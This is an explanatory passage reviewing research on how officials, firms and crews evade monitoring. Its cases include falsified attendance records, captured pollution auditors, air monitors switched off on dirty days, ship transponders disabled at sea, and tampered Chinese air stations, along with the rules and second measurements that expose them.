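The southern state of Karnataka later tried to limit that discretion. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2014), in *Deal with the Devil*, studied a scheme that the state's health officials had designed. Of 322 health centres in five districts, 140 chosen at random received a fingerprint reader and a mobile phone that sent attendance data to the state capital. The other centres kept their paper registers, which were easy to falsify. Staff who returned after several days away signed for the days they had missed.

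The state limited exemptions to five days a month for doctors and two for staff nurses. Anything more needed approval from a sub-district health officer. The state repeatedly told these officers to approve extra days only rarely, but they approved almost all of them.

The scheme still raised the attendance of medical staff by 5.5 percentage points, or 14.7%, as measured by unannounced visits. The gain came from nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, with no detectable change among doctors. In the areas these centres served, babies weighed 67 grams more at birth on average, and the share born at a low weight fell by about a quarter.

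None of this came from penalties. Absent staff were supposed to lose days of leave, but that required a formal notice, a written reply and, for some kinds of leave, the approval of two more offices. Officials never made a real effort to complete the process. The doctor had received the previous month's attendance report in only about half of the visits. The state's programme director held three video conferences to rebuke the sub-district officers, but attendance did not rise in the following days.

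Nurses may have come to work more because they disliked being seen as delinquent. The sub-district officers expected nurses to be present 23 or 24 days a month but doctors only 16, so a doctor had less of a reputation to lose. The state also had trouble filling doctors' posts, and many officials thought flexible attendance helped keep doctors in rural jobs. They had some reason to worry, because doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied, and these centres ended up with about 3% fewer nurses, technicians and pharmacists. The apparent capture may therefore have been partly a deliberate decision to accept lower attendance in order to keep staff.

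The equipment worked at only 66% of the visits. When it failed, the most common reason was that the phone was missing, uncharged or faulty. The state had planned to pay one person at each centre 500 rupees a month to look after the device, minus 50 rupees for each day it didn't work, but in the first year it paid everyone the full amount. At one point the system shut down because the state had forgotten to pay its phone bill. Because a third of the devices were out of order at any time, officials could infer very little about tampering when a device stopped sending data.

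In *The Devil is in the Details* (2017), the published version of the study, Dhaliwal and Hanna conclude that technology will not improve attendance unless officials are willing to use the data to enforce penalties. Their results are slightly more hopeful than that, since the nurses responded to monitoring alone. The conclusion holds for the doctors, who were harder to replace when absent and whom officials were least willing to confront.

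### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

Since 1996, the western state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. The problem was that each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Yet both plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

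Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers picked the auditor at random, and a central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors were paid according to how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements, known as back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

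Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system and found its audits unreliable. Auditors had reported particulate (soot and dust) levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of these plants. The back-checks found levels in that range at 19% of plants and above the limit at 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new arrangement cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

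Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 14% there. Auditors also still arranged their visits with plants in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The result fits Tirole's point about tying a supervisor's pay to a second check.

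The new arrangement also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is consistent with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

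The trial tested all the parts together, so it cannot show what any one of them would do alone. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, auditors known for leniency would still win business. A plant could also secretly pay its auditor for a favourable report if auditors were assigned at random but nobody checked their readings. There is weaker evidence for individual parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonuses began. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants. Neither change was randomly assigned, so other explanations are possible.

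### A price on pollution readings

An auditor who visits three times a year misses most of what a factory does. A meter in the chimney can record continuously, but the regulator then needs a rule for missing data. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied such a rule in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025). The regulator required 318 coal-burning plants to install continuous meters for particulates. It then randomly assigned 162 of them to a market where every kilogram of emissions required a permit. The other 156 stayed under the old regulations, which allowed penalties based only on samples that an inspector had taken in person.

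In the market, plants received most of their permits free and could buy or sell the rest. At the end of each trading period, which lasted about a month, the regulator fined any plant without enough permits twice the maximum permit price for each missing kilogram. It took the fine from a deposit the plant had paid in advance. Two plants fell short in the first period. One had also failed to pay its deposit, and the regulator closed it for two weeks.

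An earlier randomised trial tested the meters without the market and found no clear effect on pollution, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Plants apparently had little reason to change when the readings had no legal consequences, whereas the fingerprint readers in Karnataka increased nurses' attendance.

Missing data cost plants in the market money, as their readings did. Under a rule that Greenstone and colleagues describe in an appendix, the less a plant reported in a week, the higher the values substituted for its missing data. The market plants reported data more often than the comparison plants throughout the trial. The comparison plants had largely caught up by the end, when reporting exceeded 85%, so the financial incentive may mainly have made the improvement happen sooner.

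| Share of the week with data | Emissions rate assumed for the missing hours |
|---|---|
| Over 95% | The chimney's average for that week |
| 80–95% | The chimney's 75th percentile for that week |
| 50–80% | The chimney's 90th percentile for that week |
| 1–50% | The chimney's 90th percentile over the three months before the trading period |
| Under 1% | A flat 8.08 kg an hour |

The 90th percentile is the level that 90% of the readings fall below. The flat rate in the last row is more than double the average of 3.6 kg an hour per plant found in a survey before the market opened. The milder steps rely on readings from the same week, so they could still understate emissions during a gap that coincided with a plant's dirtiest hours.

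The rule treated a deliberate gap in the data the same as a power cut. When the market reopened in December 2020 after a COVID-19 lockdown, many plants were still closed. Their meters sent no data, so the rule assumed high emissions, which would have put 37 plants in violation. The closed plants petitioned the regulator, which gave them extra permits to cover emissions that had never occurred. This was sensible, but it brought back some of the discretion that a fixed rule is meant to remove. Plants held enough permits to cover their emissions in 99% of cases, or 97% without the extra permits.

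To measure the effect on pollution, the researchers filled short gaps with the same plant's average for that week or month. For longer gaps they tried several methods, including the plant's average over the whole trial and its group's average for that month. Depending on the method, they estimated that the market reduced emissions by 20% to 30%. They did not use the market's own rule for filling gaps because it is designed to overestimate emissions. The comparison plants had more gaps, so applying the rule to all plants would have made the market look more effective than it was.

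Greenstone and colleagues also show how much this result depends on what the plants emitted during the gaps in their data. If both the market plants and the comparison plants emitted at their usual average during the gaps, the reduction is about 25%. Applying the market's punitive rule to both groups would raise it to about 46%. The reduction disappears under the extreme assumption that the punitive values are right for the market plants and the usual averages are right for the comparison plants. Under a more moderate assumption, that the market plants' missing hours were as dirty as the worst tenth of their recorded hours and the comparison plants' were average, the reduction would be about 10% and could be due to chance.

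## What happens when monitors are off

The estimate from the Surat trial depended heavily on what factories emitted while their meters were not reporting, which nobody had measured. For some other monitors, researchers have found outside evidence about the missing hours, such as pollution forecasts and satellite data. These researchers could not assign the gaps at random, so they had to rule out innocent explanations for the gaps in other ways.

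### An air monitor in Jersey City

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on outdoor air pollution, but state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each area meets them. Areas that fail face expensive requirements, such as stricter permits for factories, and a state that does not deal with the problem can lose federal road funding. The state and local agencies therefore have a reason to record clean air. They also have some choice about when to record, because a monitor can usually miss up to 25% of its required samples each quarter. In many states the same agencies forecast pollution, so they know when high pollution is expected.

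In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, onto the George Washington Bridge. The closure caused five days of traffic jams and later turned out to be political revenge. A fine-particle monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The outage began three days before the lanes closed, which is consistent with either a malfunction or a planned shutdown.

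A single gap cannot settle the question, so Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, asked whether this monitor tended to stop reporting data when local officials expected bad air. They inferred those expectations from pollution alerts, which are public warnings that agencies often issue a day ahead. Jersey City had 37 alert days during the study period. When alerts ran several days in a row, the researchers kept only the first day, which left 21.

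The monitor recorded data on 88% of the days that fell 11 to 30 days before or after an alert, but on only about 78% of the days in the seven-day period centred on an alert. The drop was largest on the alert day and the day before, when the recording rate fell by about 29 percentage points, or 33%.

With only 21 alerts, a difference like this could be luck. To check, Mu and colleagues picked 21 random dates at least a month away from any real alert and repeated the calculation as if those dates were alerts. They did this 5,000 times. Ordinary faults are as likely to fall near these placebo dates as near real alerts, so the placebo results show what differences this monitor's ordinary faults would produce by chance. Only 1.4% of the placebo results were as extreme as the real one (p = 0.014).

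### Testing 1,359 monitors

The researchers then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. The monitors measured six pollutants, and all of them were supposed to record every day. Even if no agency ever timed a shutdown, about 5% of the monitors, or 68, would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The actual share was 11.7%, or about 159 monitors. Something other than chance was probably affecting many of them, but this count alone is not enough to identify which ones.

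The surplus of low p-values came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Luck alone should also have produced monitors that recorded more.

To get a more reliable list, Mu and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction. It ranks the monitors from the lowest p-value to the highest and sets a threshold for each rank, equal to 0.05 × rank ÷ 1,359. The list ends at the last monitor whose p-value is at or below its threshold. For a list of 70 monitors, the 70th needs a p-value of about 0.0026 or less. On average, no more than about 5% of the monitors on such a list should be false alarms. Roughly 70 monitors passed, so three or four may be false alarms.

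The Jersey City monitor, with a p-value of 0.014, would not make this shorter list. Its result still counts as evidence because people suspected that monitor before anyone ran the test, and the correction is for searches that start without a particular monitor in mind.

The 159 or so monitors on the longer list were clustered, with 60% of them in 14 metropolitan areas. Around Phoenix, 23 of the 86 monitors were suspicious, when chance would produce about four. Chicago had one out of 29 and Philadelphia two out of 51. The test did not use location, so the clusters suggest that the practices of regional agencies matter. However, monitors in one city often share alerts, staff and maintenance routines, so one local habit could account for many of the 23 in Phoenix, and they are not independent pieces of evidence.

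Monitors were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to be suspicious in counties that had broken a federal air standard at some point in the period, a large difference compared with the overall rate of 11.7%. This fits the idea that agencies skip dirty days to avoid or escape penalties.

### Maintenance or avoidance

Two EPA specialists who saw the findings told Mu and colleagues that local agencies might have an innocent reason for taking monitors offline, namely to service them before an expected pollution episode. The researchers replied that this does not fit the data, because any such maintenance made the monitors miss the pollution peaks. In Jersey City, for example, the recording rate was lowest on the alert day and the day before, when a monitor serviced in time would have been running again.

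This is a good argument against careful preparation as the explanation, but it does not rule out maintenance that was badly timed or took too long. The statistics show when the monitors were off but cannot establish intent.

Bad weather is another possible explanation, since it might damage instruments on the same days it traps pollution. The researchers trained several machine-learning models to predict missing days from temperature, rain, wind and other conditions. None did better than guessing that the monitor was always working.

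Intent matters for punishment, but missing readings can make the record misleading with or without it. Mu and colleagues estimated 38.6% of the missing fine-particle readings by averaging those from other monitors within 20 miles, giving more weight to closer ones. By these estimates, very dirty days at the suspicious monitors were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones, and about 23% of the missing days were above the level of the annual limit. The other monitors showed no such difference. The EPA specialists did not accept that the agencies had necessarily done anything wrong, but they agreed it was worth telling the agencies that their data looked "different".

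### A published calendar

Some air monitors are off most of the time by design. They collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch and a laboratory has to weigh. According to EPA figures from 1993, sampling every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA published the sampling dates for each year in advance, so anyone could look up when the monitors would run.

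*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on sampled and unsampled days. The satellite passed over each morning and measured how much sunlight the particles in the air scattered or absorbed. The six-day sampling cycle makes the comparison unusually convincing, because hardly anything else repeats every six days. Over a year, sampling falls about equally often on every day of the week, so weekend traffic cannot explain a difference.

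Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on sampled days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The five unsampled days in each cycle did not differ significantly from one another. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air.

Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the sampling schedule. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap around a site that sampled one day in six disappeared after its monitor was retired. These retirements also suggest that the gap came from brief cuts in pollution on sampled days, not from a regular shift of pollution to other days.

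The satellite data do not show who made the cuts, but local governments and industry may both have contributed. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely on sampled days to issue air-quality advisories, which ask residents to pollute less. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood-product factories, which often run below full capacity and may find it easier to change their schedules.

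Issuing an alert is lawful and may do some good, but issuing alerts mainly on sampled days makes those days unrepresentative. Under the one-in-six schedule, a city was more likely to issue an alert when the monitor was on, whereas in Jersey City the monitor was more likely to be off on a day with an alert. In both cases, the monitors would tend to record cleaner air than people breathed.

### The Inspector General's findings

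The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined the same problem with newer data. It used estimates of daily fine-particle levels around 1,187 monitoring sites from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 4% higher on average when sites that sample daily were off, and about 9% higher when sites that sample every third day were off. The results for sites that sample every sixth day were inconclusive.

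Zou, by contrast, found a clear gap at one-in-six sites, but at one-in-three sites found a gap only where the nearest daily monitor was far away. The two studies cover mostly different years and use different data. Both found that the air can be dirtier when monitors are off, but neither gives a dependable figure for how much dirtier.

The office also tested each site separately, with a strict correction for the number of tests. Of 423 sites that sampled intermittently, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air when their monitors were off, and only 17 had significantly better air. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large imbalance. Among 609 daily sites, however, 22 had significantly worse air when monitors were off and 24 had significantly better air. Under a looser test, 71 had worse air and 43 had better. The evidence for a gap is therefore much weaker at daily sites than at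 intermittent ones.

The office identified 173 sites in total where the air was worse when the monitor was off. At 31 of them, accounting for that gap would turn a pass under the 2024 standard into a fail.

The office wrote that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". Its average figures accounted only for whether a site was on or off, and it did not remove unusual events such as wildfires. The pollution estimates also drew partly on readings from ground monitors, so they are a less independent check than Zou's satellite data.

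The EPA objected that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the office, so outsiders cannot judge the objection. The agency's preliminary study in 2022 had found no general tendency for monitors to miss dirty days, but 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites had more missing data when pollution was high. Mu and colleagues' study similarly found abnormal behavior in a minority of monitors.

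Agencies are supposed to enter a code that explains each missing sample, but the EPA checks very few of these codes. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air district, the EPA reviewed about 20 data points in detail. The office estimated that over the three years audited, the district would have entered about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone, including almost 3,000 codes for missing values. The office found no improper use of the codes, but without more checking, the codes are no better as evidence than the "machine problems" in the nurses' attendance records.

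The EPA stopped posting the sampling calendar in December 2024 and now gives it only to air agencies and others who need it. This should help if factories are responsible for the gap, but less so if local governments are, because they still receive the dates. The agency also promised to build a tool by January 2026 that would compare monitor readings with outside data and flag unusual sites.

Live readings can cause the same problem as a calendar. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from state air monitors every five minutes, and a national news organisation later alleged that the company used them to time its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving an allegation of this kind.

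### Fishing vessels that stop transmitting

Many ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their position through the automatic identification system (AIS) so other ships can avoid them. Researchers and authorities also use the signals to look for illegal fishing. When a vessel disappears from the record, the crew may have switched off the transponder, or satellites may have failed to pick up the signal.

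In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022), Welch, Clavelle and colleagues used a set of rules to distinguish suspected switch-offs from reception gaps in 3.7 billion vessel-tracking messages from 2017 to 2019. They counted suspected switch-offs only in waters more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Their map of how much activity the switch-offs hid included only areas where satellite reception was good enough to provide more than ten positions a day. A long silence is more likely to come from the vessel if reception in the area is usually good, but investigators can infer very little from a gap where reception is poor.

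The researchers identified 55,368 suspected switch-offs, which hid between 3% and 6% of the vessels' activity. The lower figure includes at most two weeks of any gap, while the higher includes every gap in full. A long gap might begin with a deliberate switch-off and continue for some other reason, so the range is more informative than the 6% alone.

Many of these switch-offs may have been lawful, since AIS rules vary between countries and not every vessel has to carry a transponder or keep it on. Tuna vessels often switched off AIS near areas with pirates. US trawlers off Alaska probably did so to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. US authorities could still follow those trawlers through a separate government tracker, which crews cannot legally disable and competitors cannot read. Keeping a monitor's output private can therefore remove an honest reason for switching it off.

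Other gaps look more suspicious. Vessels switched off their transponders twice as often in and around disputed waters as the amount of fishing there would suggest. One vessel, the Oyang 77, disabled its transponder nine times next to Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally inside them. Another vessel switched off its transponder but left a tracker transmitting on its fishing gear. The tracker revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship, and the country where the vessel was registered confirmed that it had transferred its catch.

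These figures are several years old, and satellite methods have since improved. Radar satellites can detect large vessels even when they aren't broadcasting, so investigators can sometimes check which ships were present during a gap instead of relying on reception quality alone.

### Two rules for missing data

The US treats missing data from outdoor air monitors very differently from missing data at power plants. For outdoor monitors, the EPA generally averages the samples it has and ignores the missing ones, as long as the agency running the monitor has collected at least 75% of the required samples in each quarter. An agency that skips sampling on a few dirty days therefore lowers its average, like the factory in the earlier example.

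Falling below 75% does not automatically lead to a penalty either. The area becomes "unclassifiable", and in practice the EPA treats it like an area that meets the standard. The EPA can find a violation of the fine-particle standard from as few as 11 days of data in a quarter, which is a safeguard against an agency that hardly records at all. But this helps only if the recorded days are polluted enough to show the violation.

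Power plants have to enter a substitute value for every hour in which a required meter gives no valid reading. The federal rule, published online in eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, bases the value on how long the gap lasts and how reliable the meter has been. Reliability generally means the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours (a full year of operation) that have valid data.

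| Hours with valid data | Shorter gaps | Longer gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
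| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Under 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

Suppose a plant's sulphur dioxide usually reads 200 parts per million. One reading in ten is above 260, the highest recent reading is 400, and the plant's potential maximum is 900. If a reliable meter fails for six hours, the plant enters about 200 and loses nothing. If the meter fails for three days, the plant enters 260 for every missing hour. Once the meter has been out for 15% of the past year, the plant enters 400 even for a one-hour gap, and beyond 20% it enters 900. Plants need permits for their emissions under several trading programmes, so these higher figures cost them money.

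The steps mostly spare honest operators whose equipment rarely breaks. They also give plants a reason to keep a certified backup meter, because a plant can use that meter's readings instead of substitute data. Plants with pollution controls can use lower substitute values if they can show that the controls were working during the gap. The mildest step can miss a short burst of high emissions during a brief gap, because the burst would not affect the hours on either side.

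Mu and colleagues suggest a softer version for outdoor monitors, in which the EPA would fill each gap with an estimate from nearby monitors. This would reduce the benefit of skipping measurements on a polluted day without penalising an agency for a genuine breakdown. But more than 60% of the missing values in their data had no suitable monitor close enough. The same agency may also run the nearby monitors, in which case the estimate is not fully independent. The published version of the study, from May 2026, also considers satellites and other remote sensing as a solution.

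### What high uptime leaves open

Power plants have very few gaps in their emissions data. EPA (2021) covers 181 million operating hours at 3,963 combustion units from 2015 to 2019, with each type of measurement counted separately. The plants had valid measurements for 99.4% of these hours. Gas flow through the chimney had the most gaps, with 1.1% of hours needing substitute data. Of the 1.1 million hours with substitute data across all measurements, 42% had values that the agency considers highly likely to overestimate emissions.

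A figure of 99.4% does not show that the readings were true. Hours after a missed or failed quality test count as missing, so a valid hour means more than that the meter was switched on. But a meter can pass its tests and still receive false input at other times, and someone can alter its data afterwards. Neither would show up in the count of missing hours, even if the cost of gaps pushed operators to falsify readings.

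Uptime also covers only what the meters measure. The federal count covers carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, plus the gas flow and oxygen readings needed to calculate them. Penn State's *Impact of Monitoring Lapse Focus of Study* (2026) describes research on the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19, when many federal environmental staff were off work. Coal-fired plants emitted more particulates each day during the shutdown, which even a perfect record for the three gases would not have shown.

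The rule for missing data may not be the main cause of the high uptime either. Mu and colleagues note that specialists have credited the strict approach with the sulphur dioxide programme's near-perfect compliance, which is plausible because plants save money by keeping their meters running. But there is no comparison group of similar plants without the rule, and the plants must also meet requirements for certifying and testing their meters. The Bay Area figures are another reason for doubt. If the Inspector General's estimate is right, that district was missing less than 1% of its fine-particle data under a rule that allowed it to miss 25%. In the Surat trial, plants with no financial penalty for gaps eventually reported nearly as much data as those with one.

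## False readings exposed by a second measurement

Checking a pollution meter's readings requires measuring the same pollution in another way. China's air monitors have had an unusually long series of such checks. The central government changed who handled the readings twice within a few years, and satellites observed the air over the same cities throughout.

City officials in China had reason to want low air pollution readings. Since 2005 the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, and good results help them win promotion. It also judges them on economic growth, which suffers if they close a dirty factory. Until the early 2010s, each city's environmental bureau collected its own air readings and sent them to the central authority, which did not validate them. Public doubts grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly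 readings, which were typically higher than the official figures.

### Automating the stations

Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the stations to a network that sends readings to the central authorities and the public in real time. The network also raises an alert when readings from nearby stations conflict. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% as soon as a city's stations were automated, and stayed higher.

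The working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), covers 654 stations in 123 cities and uses the exact date each city switched to automated reporting. The researchers fitted one trend to the readings before that date and another to the readings after it, then measured the gap between the two on the day of the switch. Real pollution can rise as winter approaches or fall as factories close, but changing the reporting system would not make it jump that day. Readings rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre at the switch, to an average of 99.5 after automation, so about a third of the pollution had been missing from the reports.

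The stations kept their old PM10 instruments, so new equipment did not cause the jump. Most of the money bought instruments for pollutants they had not measured before. Satellite measurements of particles and readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities showed no jump after automation, so the air had not suddenly got worse.

The government allowed cities to switch before their deadline, so they could also have chosen a convenient date. But the gap was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the deadline. Their deadlines fell on 1 January, when pollution is high, so the researchers' seasonal adjustment and satellite data are useful checks.

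The differences between pollutants also suggest deliberate under-reporting. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials gained most from lowering that reading. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% at the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

The researchers could test 74 cities individually and found clear evidence of under-reporting in 33. In 12 cities, the estimated jump was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities were more likely to under-report. The researchers could not reliably test the other 49 cities individually because those cities had reported no PM10 data for more than two months before the switch, while they installed and tested new equipment.

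Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up under different weather data and other changes to the statistical model. With alternative weather measures, they found limited evidence of a jump in the satellite readings for part of the sample. Such a jump could matter because the argument depends on actual air quality not changing at the switch. But the jump was too small to be important and did not appear in the full sample, so they concluded that it did not undermine the original findings.

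### Tampering with automated stations

Automation made it harder to change a reading after the instrument produced it, but people could still interfere with the instrument. In 2016, officials in two districts of Xi'an tampered with automated stations to lower their readings, and seven people later received prison sentences of 15 to 22 months, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018).

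Ministry staff in Beijing found the tampering because the readings looked wrong. One afternoon, a station reported about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre while others in the same district reported more than four times as much. At a station in the other district, PM10 readings fell by 41% over three hours one evening. Nearby stations recorded an average rise of 14% over the same hours, according to the case summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. The real-time network let staff check the suspect readings against those from neighbouring stations within days.

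The local officials got into the second station even though the ministry had already hired an outside company to maintain it and unauthorised access was forbidden.

A similar case followed in the city of Linfen, where the national monitoring centre noticed abnormal data and inspectors found tampering at six stations. China Daily reported that a court sentenced 16 people, five of them to prison terms of six months to two years. *Watchdog strengthens monitoring protection* (Hou, 2020) quotes the head of the national centre, Chen Shanrong, as saying, "No data falsification can be committed without being unearthed by us." But a station whose readings are a quarter of its neighbours' is easy to notice, so these cases are weak evidence that smaller distortions would be caught.

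### Outside firms with other business in the city

In 2016 the ministry transferred the operation of nearly all of its roughly 1,500 stations from city governments to six private firms. To keep the firms independent, the ministry chose them by tender and paid their costs. Like the auditors in the Gujarat trial, the firms were therefore not chosen or paid by those they monitored, which removed the most obvious source of influence. Each firm covered cities in several provinces, which was meant to make close ties with local officials less likely. The ministry also split most provinces between two firms, probably so that it could compare neighbouring cities with different operators.

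However, a city could still hire its assigned firm for other work, such as running the city's own monitors in industrial zones. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus gave to the six firms between 2015 and 2018. It compares the contracts each city gave its assigned firm with those it gave the other five, before and after the transfer.

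After the transfer, the chance that a city gave its assigned firm a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms. The average chance before the transfer was 12.5%. These figures cover only pairs of cities and firms that had at least one contract during the four years. Across all possible pairs, the chance rose by 1.2 points from a base of 0.9%. The relative increase is about the same, but such contracts were uncommon. Of the 291 cities compared, only 34 had given one to their assigned firm.

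After a city signed its first such contract, reported levels of fine particles (PM2.5) fell by about 5%, while satellite estimates for the same areas barely changed.

The satellite estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it cannot rule out a small real improvement. But the gap between the ground and satellite readings widened by a statistically significant amount, which a real improvement should not have caused.

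Fisman and colleagues tested whether the cities that buy monitoring services are just the ones trying hardest to clean up. They compared cities that hired their assigned firm with cities that hired one of the other five firms in the same month. Reported PM2.5 fell more in this comparison, by about 8%, and satellite readings again showed no change. If cities were rewarding firms that were already lenient, reported pollution would also have fallen in the months before a contract, but it did not.

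The contracts themselves could have innocent explanations. A city might hire a firm because it has got to know it, but familiarity should build up slowly, and the contracts increased abruptly after the transfer. A city might also want equipment that matches the national stations, but the researchers found one firm's equipment list, and none of the six firms made anything on it. Neither explanation would account for the divergence from the satellite readings. Still, the evidence is statistical and does not prove that any particular city and firm had a deal.

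### Officials who could still be promoted

If officials wanted low readings to help their careers, those with no chance of promotion should have had less reason to win over the monitoring firm. Chinese city leaders usually retire at 60, and a new post normally requires at least three years of service. An official over 57 at the National People's Congress in March 2018, when many promotions took place, was therefore unlikely to be promoted.

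Fisman and colleagues compared cities by the age of their Communist Party secretary, the most powerful official in each city. They left out four large cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, whose secretaries retire at 65. Contracts with the assigned firm rose by a statistically insignificant 3.5 points where the secretary was 58 or older, and by about 22 points more than that where the secretary was 57 or younger. The effect dropped sharply between 57 and 58, and it is hard to think of another reason why cities with leaders one year apart in age should differ so much. The contrast is weaker with the four large cities included, because contracts then also rose significantly under the older secretaries.

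### Fewer penalties near the stations

Low readings also reduced the pressure on officials to punish polluters. Before these contracts, a plant had about a 2.9% chance of an air-pollution penalty in any quarter. Afterwards, the chance fell by about 0.9 percentage points for plants within 15 kilometres of a national station and rose by about 1.3 percentage points for those 30 to 45 kilometres away. The increase for distant plants is only weakly significant, but the difference between the two groups is clearer. Penalties for water, noise and soil pollution did not shift in this way.

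On average, the plants near stations had almost twice the assets of the distant ones and emitted about 1.5 times as much nitrogen oxide. Officials therefore seem to have been more lenient with the plants that mattered most to the economy and air quality.

Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in air quality in the cities concerned. The estimate applies only to the more polluted half of cities, where satellite estimates of PM2.5 improved by 0.56 micrograms less in cities that had hired their assigned firm. The cleaner half showed no clear difference. To get the percentages, the researchers compared the 0.56-microgram shortfall with a gain of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms that the economists Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng had estimated for the earlier real-time monitoring programme, so the percentages measure the loss against the benefit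 of a different reform.

### Power plants under tighter limits

Satellites can also check the meters inside chimneys. In July 2014 China lowered its limit on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from the plants' own meters with satellite measurements before and after the change.

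A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide above an area, whatever its source. The researchers therefore used only plants that made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres, which left 35 of the 256 plants in their data.

| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change on plants' meters | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | About −28% | About −19% |
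| Key regions | 50 | About −40% | No detectable change |

The percentages in the table are converted from the logarithmic changes reported by Karplus and colleagues, which are −0.325 and −0.208 for the other regions and −0.509 and 0.004 for the key regions. In the other regions, the two sources agreed almost exactly when the analysis included only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity. This suggests that the satellites could detect real cuts, and that the absence of a cut in the satellite data for the key regions is informative.

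The key-region result seems to rest on only about seven plants, judging by the number of monthly observations, and both estimates are imprecise. False readings are one possible explanation, but plants may instead have shifted production to dirtier units without meters. In that case, every reading could be true even though the record as a whole was misleading. Nearby factories do not seem to be responsible, since their meters showed no significant change.

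Gaps in the data are another clue to misreporting. Plants in the key regions sometimes stopped recording data for a period, 19 days on average, and said their pollution controls were not working properly during that time. Once the new limits took effect, these plants' reported compliance improved substantially after such gaps, while plants elsewhere showed little change. Repairs could explain some of the improvement, but the regional difference is consistent with the tougher limit giving plants in the key regions a stronger incentive to misreport.

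Penalties for falsifying data were historically lower than those for breaking the limit, and enforcement theory predicts tampering under those conditions. Even so, many plants reported their own violations. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100% to about 50% when the new standard took effect. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal.

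### What makes a second reading useful

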